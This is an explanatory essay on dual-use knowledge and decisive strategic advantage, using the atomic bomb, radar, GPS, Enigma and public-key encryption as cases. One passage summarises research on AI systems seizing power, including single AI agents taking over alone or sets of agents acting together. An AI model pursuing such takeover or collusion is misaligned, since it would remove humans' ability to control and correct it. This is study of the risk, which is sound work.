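# Dual-use knowledge and the strategic advantage of a single holder

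## What dual-use knowledge and decisive advantage mean

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge with both civilian and military uses, or both beneficial and harmful ones. Nuclear physics is the standard example. Hospitals use it to treat tumours, utilities to make electricity, and nine states to build weapons. Much of the strategic interest in such knowledge concerns cases where a government or other actor learns something about nature or mathematics that nobody else knows, such as that a certain heavy nucleus can split or that a widely used cipher has a weakness. The question is when this makes the actor militarily stronger and when, if ever, it makes the actor unbeatable.

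To get stronger, an actor has to turn the knowledge into something its armed forces can use before rivals do the same or find a counter. Becoming unbeatable is much harder, because rivals react and some of them have nuclear weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the usual term for that kind of superiority, "decisive strategic advantage", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Writers on AI policy now often use the term, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

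### Two senses of dual use

Export law uses the civilian-and-military sense of "dual-use". *Dual-use export controls*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, defines dual-use items as those that serve both civil and military purposes, including software and technology. A clear example is GPS, the satellite navigation system that the US Department of Defense built and that now guides both missiles and taxis. The legal definition does not depend on whether the military use is bad.

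Scientists and ethicists more often use "dual use" to mean that knowledge can bring both benefit and harm. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) trace this sense to the 1950s, when nuclear energy and atomic weapons made people weigh the possible harms of research. Nuclear research has counted as "born classified", or secret from the moment it is produced, ever since. In the 1970s advances in biology raised fears of new biological weapons, and work on viruses, bacteria and toxins has shaped the concept since then. The military and harmful senses overlap only in part, since a vaccine for soldiers is a military use that is hardly harmful, and a poisoner can do harm with no army behind him.

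Neither sense has a precise boundary. German toy makers were very good at producing small, reliable clockwork motors, and in both world wars that skill was used to make fuzes for shells and bombs. If a wind-up toy counts as dual-use, the label excludes almost nothing. *A note on the definition of "dual use"* (2009) proposes classifying things by people's actual capacity and willingness to use them for bad ends, rather than by the mere possibility that somebody might. *The limits of dual use*, an article on neuroscience research, calls the term itself misleading because it assumes a clear division between civilian and military life that no longer exists. It recommends that regulators instead name specific harmful uses in politics, security, intelligence and the military.

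The broad label "dual-use" does little harm in questions of strategy, as long as nobody treats it as settling them. There is seldom any doubt that a piece of knowledge is dual-use, but the amount of work needed to put it to military use varies enormously, as does the number of actors able to do that work.

### Facts, methods, artefacts and problem-solvers

The amount of work depends partly on the form the knowledge takes. The 2009 note sorts dual-use things into research, technologies and artefacts. A slightly different division, based on how easily each thing passes from one holder to another, suits the strategic question better.

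Facts and theorems are the easiest kinds of knowledge to pass on. One sentence is enough to tell someone that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them, but that knowledge does nothing on its own.

A method is a way of getting something done, and it usually needs equipment and practice. The Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, gave farmers cheap fertiliser and gave Germany explosives during the First World War. Many methods in biology also have dual uses. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Dual use in biology and biomedicine* points out that the basic laboratory techniques that serve human health may also be used to develop biological warfare agents, so an inspector has trouble telling permitted work from prohibited work from the techniques alone.

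An artefact is a made object, such as the image intensifier in night-vision goggles. Infantry and wildlife film-makers use the same component. A customs officer searching a suitcase can find an image intensifier but not a theorem.

A general problem-solver produces new facts, methods and designs on request. A good research institute is one, and an AI system able to do research would be another, much faster one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads across most of an economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. A system that designs medicines might also be used for any of the tasks that Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list for a country that alone possessed very capable AI: developing new offensive or defensive weapons, carrying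 out devastating cyberattacks and running foreign influence campaigns. The owner of a problem-solver can search for many weapons, and for counters to other people's, whereas a secret fact makes perhaps one weapon possible. Someone must still turn each discovery into a working capability.

### From discovery to political result

The path from knowledge to power has five stages. A *discovery* is a new fact, theorem or idea. A *working capability* is a device or procedure that has done the job at least once in a test. A *fielded force* has the capability in useful numbers, with trained people and plans for using it. A *lead* is the time a rival needs to match the front-runner's current capability. A *political result* is another government doing or accepting something it would otherwise have refused. Progress can stop between any stage and the next, and there are historical examples of each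 such failure.

A discovery may not yield a capability for decades. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, some thirty years before anyone built one. As Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Wells knew from the physics of his day that the decay of radium involved tremendous energy, but neither he nor anyone else knew how to release such energy quickly. Pimpale takes the episode as evidence that people can foresee dangerous technologies. It is equally good evidence that people can foresee a weapon without knowing how to build it.

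A working capability may take a long time to become a deployed force, and a rival may deploy it first. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the timetable of the first Columbia-class submarine, which is to carry American nuclear missiles. Construction formally began in 2020 and is due to end in 2031, an eleven-year build for a navy that has built such submarines before. In *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, a report for the research organisation RAND, McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas argue that institutions, budgets and politics can all stop an innovator from adopting its own innovation. They give the example of the Soviet marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who in the 1970s and 1980s developed a theory of a smaller army built on advanced technology. The United States invested heavily in a version of his concept and fielded the related weapons first.

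A fielded force may give only a short lead, or one of little value. The United States revealed its stealth aircraft in 1980. McClintock and his co-authors report that Russia and China now have similar capabilities, although they rate Russia's aircraft as closer to an older generation. They also report that both countries have found ways to reduce, but not eliminate, the benefits of stealth. GPS could be countered more cheaply. Some analysts predicted as early as 1995 that adversaries could offset it by jamming, which has become routine in recent wars, though only locally and for limited periods. A jammer makes the other side's navigation system less useful but doesn't give its owner one, so a lead can lose value even if it lasts just as long.

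Enthusiasts for new weapons most often skip the last link, from military superiority to the political result it is meant to achieve. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the side that was stronger by every measure failed to get the political order it wanted. Iraq fits the list less well than the others, since the invasion did remove the regime but the United States could not control what came next. Force can even produce the opposite of the intended result. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor succeeded as an operation, but it united the American public behind the war. Imposing a political result on a nuclear-armed opponent is harder still. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that nuclear deterrence is a key check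 on even technologically very powerful states when they try to impose their preferences on less advanced ones.

The timing of the links matters as much as their strength. If a rival needs three years to catch up and the new weapon takes eleven years to build, the lead will be gone before the weapon is ready. Slow construction hurts defenders too, as *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues using the example of the submarine. If AI speeds up science considerably, an adversary might find ways to defeat a deterrent faster than its owner could modify it.

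### Advantage, lead and first move

McClintock and his co-authors define an advantage as a better condition or a more favourable circumstance, and then ask what it is better than. People usually compare themselves with the adversary, but someone deciding whether to act first should compare the outcome of acting with the outcome of waiting. A state that unveils a secret weapon may remain ahead of its rival and still be worse off than if it had kept the weapon secret, because the rival now knows what to copy or counter.

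In game theory, a player has a first-mover advantage if moving first brings a better outcome than moving without knowledge of the other side's choice. An opponent who can see the first move gains information, and in some games that information is worth more than moving first.

A lead is a length of time, which is different from the size of the gap in capability. Six months can separate two nearly identical armies, or two very different ones if technology is moving fast. A lead can also be temporary. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) is a RAND study of competition over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. It treats a first-mover advantage as an initial, time-limited lead. It reserves the phrase "decisive economic advantage" for a condition in which AI capability, its use across the economy and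 reinvestment feed one another until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance. This definition concerns the leader's capacity and doesn't depend on whether it intends to dominate anyone.

### Bostrom's definition and the singleton

Bostrom also defines a decisive strategic advantage in terms of capacity. In the wording that Sytsma quotes, an actor has one when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Money, allies and geography therefore count as well as technology. Pimpale notes that Bostrom carefully separated having such an advantage from being willing to use it.

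The threshold for decisive advantage depends on the state of the world. The EA Forum's online reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, since the dominant party might have to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. Several governments could devastate much of the world today without being able to control it.

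Nine years before the book, in *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applied it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy. It would also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

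Singletons could take many forms. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) that nobody could threaten or thwart. A singleton could contain great internal variety, as a liberal state does. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no government in the usual sense, if everyone came to follow one self-enforcing moral code. He sees a benefit in a singleton's ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, and a large danger in everything depending on it. When one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it or take in its emigrants, but under a bad singleton nobody is left to do so.

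A singleton could form if one party gained a decisive lead in technology and used it to stop others from catching up, especially in the fields that matter to its security. But a singleton and a decisive advantage can each exist without the other, because the first is an arrangement of the world and the second is a power that somebody holds. A holder might decline to use the power, and states might form a world government by treaty with no dominant member. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, though he called the question open. His main evidence was the long historical trend from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies, which is thin support for a forecast.

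### Stricter and looser definitions

Later writers define the term in different ways. Patell and Guest, borrowing wording from forthcoming work by Coates, define a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely, which makes duration an explicit requirement. They add that the holder must reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below an unacceptably disastrous level, so survival is in effect a requirement too. They doubt that such an advantage is possible at all. According to *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, believers in AI dominance understand it as military and economic superiority so overwhelming that the leader could neutralise everyone else's defences at little cost or risk. In Mateusz's most ambitious version, the holder imposes its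 values without doing unacceptable moral harm and makes its influence last.

Pimpale proposes a test that is easier to apply. An actor has a decisive advantage if it has the unilateral ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop every other actor from developing technology stronger than its own while it continues its own development. The actor doesn't have to rule the others at first, because Pimpale reasons that it will come to dominate them in time. This test is looser than Bostrom's definition about control but stricter about will. Pimpale gives the example of a biological weapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few. A terrorist group might be willing to use it to gain power, but a democracy never would, so the weapon would give only the terrorist group a decisive advantage. Under Bostrom's definition, this difference in willingness would not matter.

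Work on the risk that AI systems themselves seize power adds two further variants. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* distinguishes a unilateral advantage, where one AI agent could take over without help from other AI agents, from a coordination advantage, where a set of agents would succeed only by acting together. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, sets a much lower threshold with the "major strategic advantage", which is enough technological and other advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala defines such a risk as one of serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths.

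A hypothetical capability shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a state could carry out a disarming strike, an attack that destroys or disables its rivals' nuclear forces before they can use them, against every rival at once, and suffer only damage that it considers bearable. Suppose also that the rivals would rebuild their forces within three years and hide them better.

| Definition | What the holder must be able to do | Does the three-year capability qualify? |
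|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's book | Achieve complete world domination | Only if three years are enough to turn disarmed rivals into governed ones |
| Patell and Guest | Secure preferred outcomes across all levers of power, indefinitely | No, unless the holder uses the time to prevent rebuilding for good |
| Pimpale, general test | Halt rivals' stronger technology, and plausibly be willing to | Only for a government prepared to strike and then to police the result |
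| Sotala, major advantage | Pose a catastrophic risk to human society | Yes, and so does a large nuclear arsenal today |

Pimpale's usage shifts on this case. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a later instalment of the same series, counts a state as having a decisive strategic advantage once it can incapacitate all other states' nuclear arsenals without receiving unacceptable damage in return. By that standard the three-year capability qualifies, even if the holder could not then stop anyone's research. A disarmed country still has its scientists, factories and conventional army, and occupying it would require another war. The slip is easy to make because a state that cannot retaliate looks beaten. This difference between definitions affects much of the argument over AI and decisive advantage. A sceptic who proves that any lead would fade within a few years has refuted Patell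 and Guest's version, but has not ruled out a successful first strike.

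## How a discovery in physics became a weapon

Nuclear fission went from a puzzling laboratory result to a tested weapon in six and a half years. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, which is only a little more than half as heavy as uranium, among the products. Every nuclear reaction then known changed a nucleus by a small fragment at most, so the two chemists had a solid result but could not explain it.

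The physicist Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled Germany, worked out the explanation with her nephew Otto Frisch. *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (Meitner and Frisch, 1939) compares a heavy nucleus to a drop of liquid. Something like surface tension holds the drop together, but its electric charge weakens that tension, and in uranium the two effects nearly cancel. Capturing one neutron can then make the drop divide into two halves, which repel each other with about 200 million electronvolts of energy. Meitner and Frisch calculated that figure from the size and charge of the nucleus, and the known difference in mass between uranium and middle-weight elements gave about the same amount. Frisch soon confirmed the splitting in Copenhagen with a simple ionization chamber, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The explanation appeared in *Nature*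 on 11 February 1939, where physicists in other countries could read it.

### Why physicists thought of a bomb

Burning one carbon atom releases about 4 electronvolts, and splitting one uranium nucleus releases some 50 million times as much. Because uranium atoms are about twenty times heavier than carbon atoms, uranium releases roughly two and a half million times as much energy per kilogram. But this energy would have had no practical use if each fission needed a neutron from a laboratory source.

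A chain reaction removes that need. If a splitting nucleus frees two neutrons and each splits another nucleus, the number of fissions doubles at every step. The eightieth doubling alone would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium, in a tiny fraction of a second. In a real lump of uranium, many neutrons escape or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. Whether the reaction grows or dies out therefore depends on how many neutrons each fission frees, which nobody knew in February 1939.

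Within weeks, two groups at Columbia University in New York and one in Paris had estimated how many neutrons each fission releases. The Columbia groups estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The Paris group estimated between three and four, and the true value is about 2.5. Leo Szilard, who led one of the Columbia groups, recalled thinking on the night of his experiment that "the world was headed for grief", according to a US Department of Energy history on OSTI.

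Most of his colleagues were calmer, with good reason. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Only about 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Physicists who considered a bomb in 1939 pictured tons of natural uranium, and they were right that such a bomb would not work, but hardly any of them had considered separating out uranium-235 in quantity.

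### The attempt to withhold publication

Szilard had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history drawn largely from the physicists' own papers, describes how Szilard patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists suspected that he wanted the patent for the money. They also thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

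Szilard tried again in New York in January 1939. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who headed the Paris group, that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission frees neutrons. The Columbia physicists had sent their own papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, but then asked the journal to hold them. At the end of the month Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, so that the date of receipt protected their priority. Editors would delay printing, and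 cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

Two prominent British physicists promised to support the scheme, the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. But Joliot then cabled that he had studied the question and wanted to publish at once.

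Accounts differ on why Joliot refused. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, attributes his refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*, submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart had the cables and the recollections of Joliot's colleagues, and his fuller explanation is more convincing. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His group did not believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia physics. They expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and they needed to publish first to raise money for it. They also doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. An American press report had also persuaded them, wrongly, that the Washington group had already announced their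 result.

Apart from that mistake, these were reasonable worries for any member of a voluntary pact among competitors. A laboratory that kept quiet while another published would lose the credit and the funding without keeping the discovery secret.

The French estimate of the number of neutrons appeared on 22 April 1939 and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists wrote jointly to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper may also have helped start Soviet research. The French number was too high, which must have strengthened the case for government funding.

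Secrecy worked better the following year, when the facts being withheld were more technical and much of Europe was at war. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the number. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, eventually sided with Szilard, and the number stayed unpublished. Later that year German scientists measured carbon's absorption themselves, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, but never obtained enough of it.

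Weart suggests that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. With the figure, Germany might well have had a working reactor sooner. But a bomb would have required much more work, and the German government never showed much sign of wanting to pay for it.

Another withheld paper, by Louis Turner at Princeton, predicted that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with fission, published evidence of the first step in this transformation, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. By then an American admiral had told the physicists to arrange whatever censorship they thought necessary. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him papers that might be sensitive, which his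 committee then cleared or held back. Within weeks the committee had stopped sensitive fission papers from appearing in American journals, although it had no legal power to do so.

### What Soviet physicists made of the silence

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had co-discovered the spontaneous fission of uranium in 1940, noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded from this that the Americans had a secret project, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start one too.

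The importance of Flerov's letter is easy to exaggerate. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, nobody knows whether Stalin saw it. Soviet intelligence had meanwhile obtained a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, which probably counted for more. Soviet scientists also did not need Flerov's inference to see the military potential. Maslov (1941), in *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*, had already made the case in a secret letter to the Soviet defence commissar, relying on recent papers, most of them from abroad.

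Breit's committee stopped the publication of fission research only after the most important general facts were in print. Flerov could tell from the absence of new papers that somebody was working on a bomb, but not which moderator they had chosen or how they meant to produce the material.

The Soviet leadership ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942, while the German army was deep inside the country. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025) report in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* that the laboratory responsible still had only 100 people in 1944, including support staff.

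### The industrial bottleneck

By then the obstacle was obtaining the material. Early in 1940 Frisch and another refugee, Rudolf Peierls, calculated at the University of Birmingham that a bomb would need kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235 rather than tons of ordinary uranium, but nobody had even a gram. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by only about 1%, so separating them in quantity requires very large plants. Plutonium is chemically different from uranium and easier to separate, but making enough of it requires large reactors, as well as plants to process dangerously radioactive fuel.

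Governments were slow to fund this work. The American programme received its first $6,000 in February 1940. According to Smyth, sixteen projects worth about $300,000 in all had been approved by November 1941, nearly three years after the discovery of fission. By then, the budget of the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already reached several million dollars. Washington decided to enlarge the effort in December 1941, persuaded in part by optimistic reports from Britain and the US National Academy of Sciences.

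The resulting Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Over 90% of the cost went on building factories and producing fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium in which a bomb's chain reaction takes place. The rest went on developing and making the weapons. Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, which settled the main scientific doubt about reactors. The project needed another two and a half years, and huge plants in Tennessee and Washington state, to produce enough material for the test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

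Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all had the basic physics by 1940. British scientists saw before the Americans that a uranium-235 bomb was practical, but they had too few people to work on plutonium as well. Britain eventually contributed its experts to the American project. In Japan, the physicist Yoshio Nishina ran a small army project to separate uranium, but it never produced a useful amount.

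A scientific error and a lack of industrial plant both held Germany back. The error was an incorrect carbon measurement, and correcting it would have removed only one of the country's handicaps. Lowenhaupt, in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a declassified CIA history, reports that German scientists ended the war just short of a self-sustaining reaction. They had worked out most of reactor theory, but had poor coordination and "paltry official backing". According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the German physicist Werner Heisenberg envied the Americans their several cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator, when Germany had none.

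The Soviet programme is the best evidence of how much information alone helped. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs passed on a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and in August Stalin ordered a crash programme. The first Soviet test came four years later, in August 1949. The New York Review of Books article notes that the Americans took about as long to get from the start of the Manhattan Project to their first test. Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work and had a description of one, but they first had to find uranium, purify graphite and build reactors. Because the Soviet Union started with a smaller industrial base and a country in ruins, it would presumably have taken longer without the stolen information.

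American officials seem to have judged that much of the science no longer needed protecting. They published Smyth's account within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, although it too helped Soviet scientists choose between methods. According to APS News (2024), the army issued a statement in 1946 asking to release wartime research that would not endanger national security. Much of the later effort to control nuclear exports went into materials and equipment, which are harder to obtain than knowledge of the physics.

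### Radar and relativity

The cavity magnetron, a valve that generates powerful radio waves of very short wavelength, reached the armed forces much faster. John Randall and Harry Boot first ran theirs in February 1940, at the same university where Frisch and Peierls were thinking about uranium. By that summer British researchers had used one to detect an aircraft. In the spring of 1941 the Royal Navy was using a magnetron radar on a small escort ship to look for surfaced submarines.

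The width of a radar beam depends on the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At the 1.5-metre wavelength of earlier airborne sets, a ten-degree beam needs an antenna more than eight metres wide, which no fighter could carry. At the magnetron's wavelength of ten centimetres, a dish about sixty centimetres wide is enough. The magnetron's military value was therefore obvious to anyone who already used radar. Britain already had radar stations, trained operators and firms that made radio valves, so the magnetron replaced one component of an existing system.

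In the 1930s, Soviet engineers built a device similar to the British magnetron, and they described it in a journal in 1940, but the Soviet Union had no comparable radar programme ready to use it. Germany, which did have advanced radar, recovered a magnetron from a British bomber that crashed near Rotterdam in February 1943. Its navy still took until the autumn to equip submarines with receivers that could detect the new magnetron radar.

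Albert Einstein completed general relativity, his theory of gravity, in 1915, but it had no comparable military use until GPS, about six decades later. GPS satellites carry atomic clocks, and a receiver uses their signals to calculate its distance from each satellite. Weaker gravity at that height makes the clocks run about 45 microseconds a day faster than clocks on the ground, while the satellites' speed slows them by about 7. According to Ohio State University, the net gain is 38 microseconds a day, and ignoring it would make a position fix wrong after only two minutes. Light travels about 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds, so small clock errors produce large distance errors.

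The system owed even less to the theory than this suggests. When engineers launched the first satellite in 1977, there was still some doubt about the size of the correction, and even whether it should be positive or negative. They had fitted an adjustable device to correct the clock, but first they let the clock run for three weeks and measured its rate, which agreed with the prediction to within 1%. Engineers who had never heard of Einstein would have seen the clock running fast and could have corrected it by trial and error. But they could not have built the system without the rockets, satellites and atomic clocks, none of which existed in 1915.

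### What decided the speed

A state that alone knew of general relativity in 1915 would have gained no military advantage from it for decades, and money could not have shortened the wait because nobody would have known what to spend it on. In the case of fission, physicists were discussing bombs within weeks of hearing about the discovery, and after 1940 they could specify fairly well what a programme had to produce. Most of the delay after that was in construction, which the United States shortened by paying for several production methods at once.

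Radar needed far less construction than the bomb and was easier to copy, because the magnetron went into sets that industry already knew how to build. A working magnetron came down intact in a crashed aircraft, and a country with a radar industry could learn most of what mattered by examining it. The plants in Tennessee and Washington state were much harder to reproduce, even for a government with a good description of the bomb. A discovery that can quickly be turned into a weapon may therefore give its holder a shorter lead than one that takes years of building, unless the holder can keep it secret.

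## Which mathematical results have military value

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that number theory and relativity had so far served no "warlike purpose", and he expected this to remain true for many years. Hardy knew that gunners and aircraft designers needed mathematics, but he found ballistics and aerodynamics ugly and dull, and refused to count them as "real" mathematics.

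Hardy was roughly right about relativity, which found little practical use until GPS. He did worse with quantum mechanics, which he thought almost as useless but which now underlies technologies such as the internet, according to the mathematics magazine Plus. His forecast for number theory held until the 1970s, when the field became a basis for encryption. But military intelligence had already begun using a different branch of pure mathematics eight years before his book came out. The work was secret, so Hardy had no way of knowing about it.

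### Permutations and the Enigma machine

Enigma was a German cipher machine with 26 keys and 26 lamps. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped some pairs of letters, and then through three wired drums. A fixed drum at the end sent the current back by another path, and a lamp showed the enciphered letter. The right-hand drum turned one step at every key press, so the substitution kept changing. Because of the fixed drum, any setting that turned x into y also turned y into x, so the receiver could decipher a message by typing it in at the same setting. At any one moment, the machine therefore swapped the 26 letters in 13 pairs.

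Every operator began the day's messages from the same drum position. For each message, he chose a three-letter key and typed it twice, so the message began with six enciphered letters. The first and fourth therefore stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, saw that this repetition linked the first and fourth letters of each message. His paper *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher* (1980) gives the example of three messages from one day that begin dmq vbn, von puy and puc fmq. In the first message, the same unknown letter was enciphered as d in first place and as v in fourth. The second message links v to p in the same way, and the third links p to f. About 80 messages were usually enough to find the links for all 26 letters, which formed closed loops.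 On the day in the example, the loops contained 10, 10, 2, 2, 1 and 1 letters.

The lengths come in matching pairs because of Rejewski's theorem. If two rearrangements each consist only of swaps, carrying out one after the other produces loops in pairs of equal length. The theorem also lets a codebreaker work backwards from the loops to the swaps. Any two letters that the machine swapped must lie in different loops of the same length, and one known swap fixes all the others in those two loops. Two loops of ten letters can fit together in 10 ways, and two loops of two letters in 2 ways. That leaves 20 possible sets of swaps for the first letter, out of nearly eight trillion ways to pair up an alphabet. The second and third letters on the same day allow 27 and 13 possibilities, which makes 7,020 combinations in all.

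Rejewski chose among them by guessing the habits of the operators, who were lazy and liked keys such as jjj. He credits long tests, imagination and "sometimes an ounce of luck".

Rejewski now knew what the machine did to the first six letters of a message, but not how its makers had wired it. The wiring appeared in six equations with three unknowns: the plugboard, the right-hand drum and the rest of the machine. He never found out whether anyone could solve them without further data. In December 1932 French intelligence gave the Poles tables of German daily keys, which it had bought from a German official. The tables included the plugboard settings, so he could solve for the right-hand drum. The Germans changed the order of the drums from time to time, so each one eventually came to the right-hand position, where he could work out its wiring.

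He also had to guess how the keyboard connected to the drums, and he tried alphabetical order, which was correct. According to the BBC's *How Poles cracked Nazi Enigma secret*, the British codebreaker Dilly Knox struggled with the machine's wiring until he met the Poles in July 1939.

Mathematics might have been enough without the purchased tables. Two days with the same drum settings but different plugs would have made the equations solvable. Although there were 105,456 drum settings, such a pair would probably turn up within several hundred days. But somebody would have had to recognise the pair and then check many cases, so the tables at least saved a lot of time.

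Permutation theory also helped with the separate task of reading messages every day. The plugboard changes the letters in a loop but not the loop's length, so the lengths depend only on the drums. The Poles built a device, the cyclometer, to find the lengths for every drum setting, and recorded them in a catalogue where they could look up each day's pattern. The Germans made the catalogue useless in September 1938 by changing the procedure for keys. In December they added two more drums to choose from, which raised the number of possible drum orders from 6 to 60. The Poles could not afford the equipment to keep up.

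The British codebreakers at Bletchley Park received the Polish results in 1939. They guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, then used machines called bombes to search for drum settings consistent with the guess. They had built about 200 bombes by the end of the war. The American Mathematical Society's *Marian Rejewski and the First Break into Enigma* contrasts the tiny Polish team with the thousands of people who later intercepted, deciphered and interpreted German signals. Even this larger workforce sometimes needed captured papers. When German submarines adopted a fourth drum in February 1942, Bletchley Park could not read their messages for ten months, until British sailors took documents from a sinking submarine.

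Permutation theory was about a century old in 1932, and any German mathematician could have read about it in a library. The Poles had an advantage because they knew it worked against the Enigma machine, and that knowledge is much easier to keep secret than a theorem.

### Public-key encryption and GCHQ

Enigma's users all needed the same secret settings, which somebody had to deliver. Public-key encryption makes this delivery unnecessary. Each user publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it. The best-known version is RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman presented in 1977.

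For example, suppose the receiver picks two prime numbers, p = 3 and q = 11, and publishes their product, n = 33. He computes (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20 and keeps the result secret. He then publishes an exponent that shares no factor with 20 except 1, such as 3, and finds a private exponent that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. Here 7 works, since 3 × 7 = 21.

To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, which gives 27,512,614,111, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message. This works because of a theorem Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century.

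In this RSA example, an eavesdropper knows the modulus n = 33, the public exponent 3 and the ciphertext 31, but needs the private exponent 7. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate the 7 at once, so the system's security depends on n being too large to factor. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* puts the usual size of n at 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits. In September 2026 it reported that a 260-digit number of this kind had been factored.

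GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, developed public-key cryptography before academic researchers did. James Ellis argued there in 1970 that two people could communicate secretly without sharing a key beforehand, but he didn't know enough number theory to find a way. Clifford Cocks, a new recruit who knew number theory, worked out essentially the RSA method in 1973. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a method for agreeing on a key over an open line, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published independently in 1976. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until 1997.

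Britain gained very little from being four years ahead in public-key encryption. Computers of the early 1970s were slow at arithmetic with numbers hundreds of digits long. Armies and embassies already had couriers and a central office to issue keys, so the invention solved a problem they already had under control. It also didn't help GCHQ read anybody else's messages. It was most useful to strangers who wanted to do business over an open network, and they could hardly use a method that was an official secret.

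### A secret attack and a published one

A new attack on ciphers can be very valuable as a secret, because it works only as long as the target keeps using a vulnerable cipher. Differential cryptanalysis is an example. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at how the encrypted messages differ. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key.

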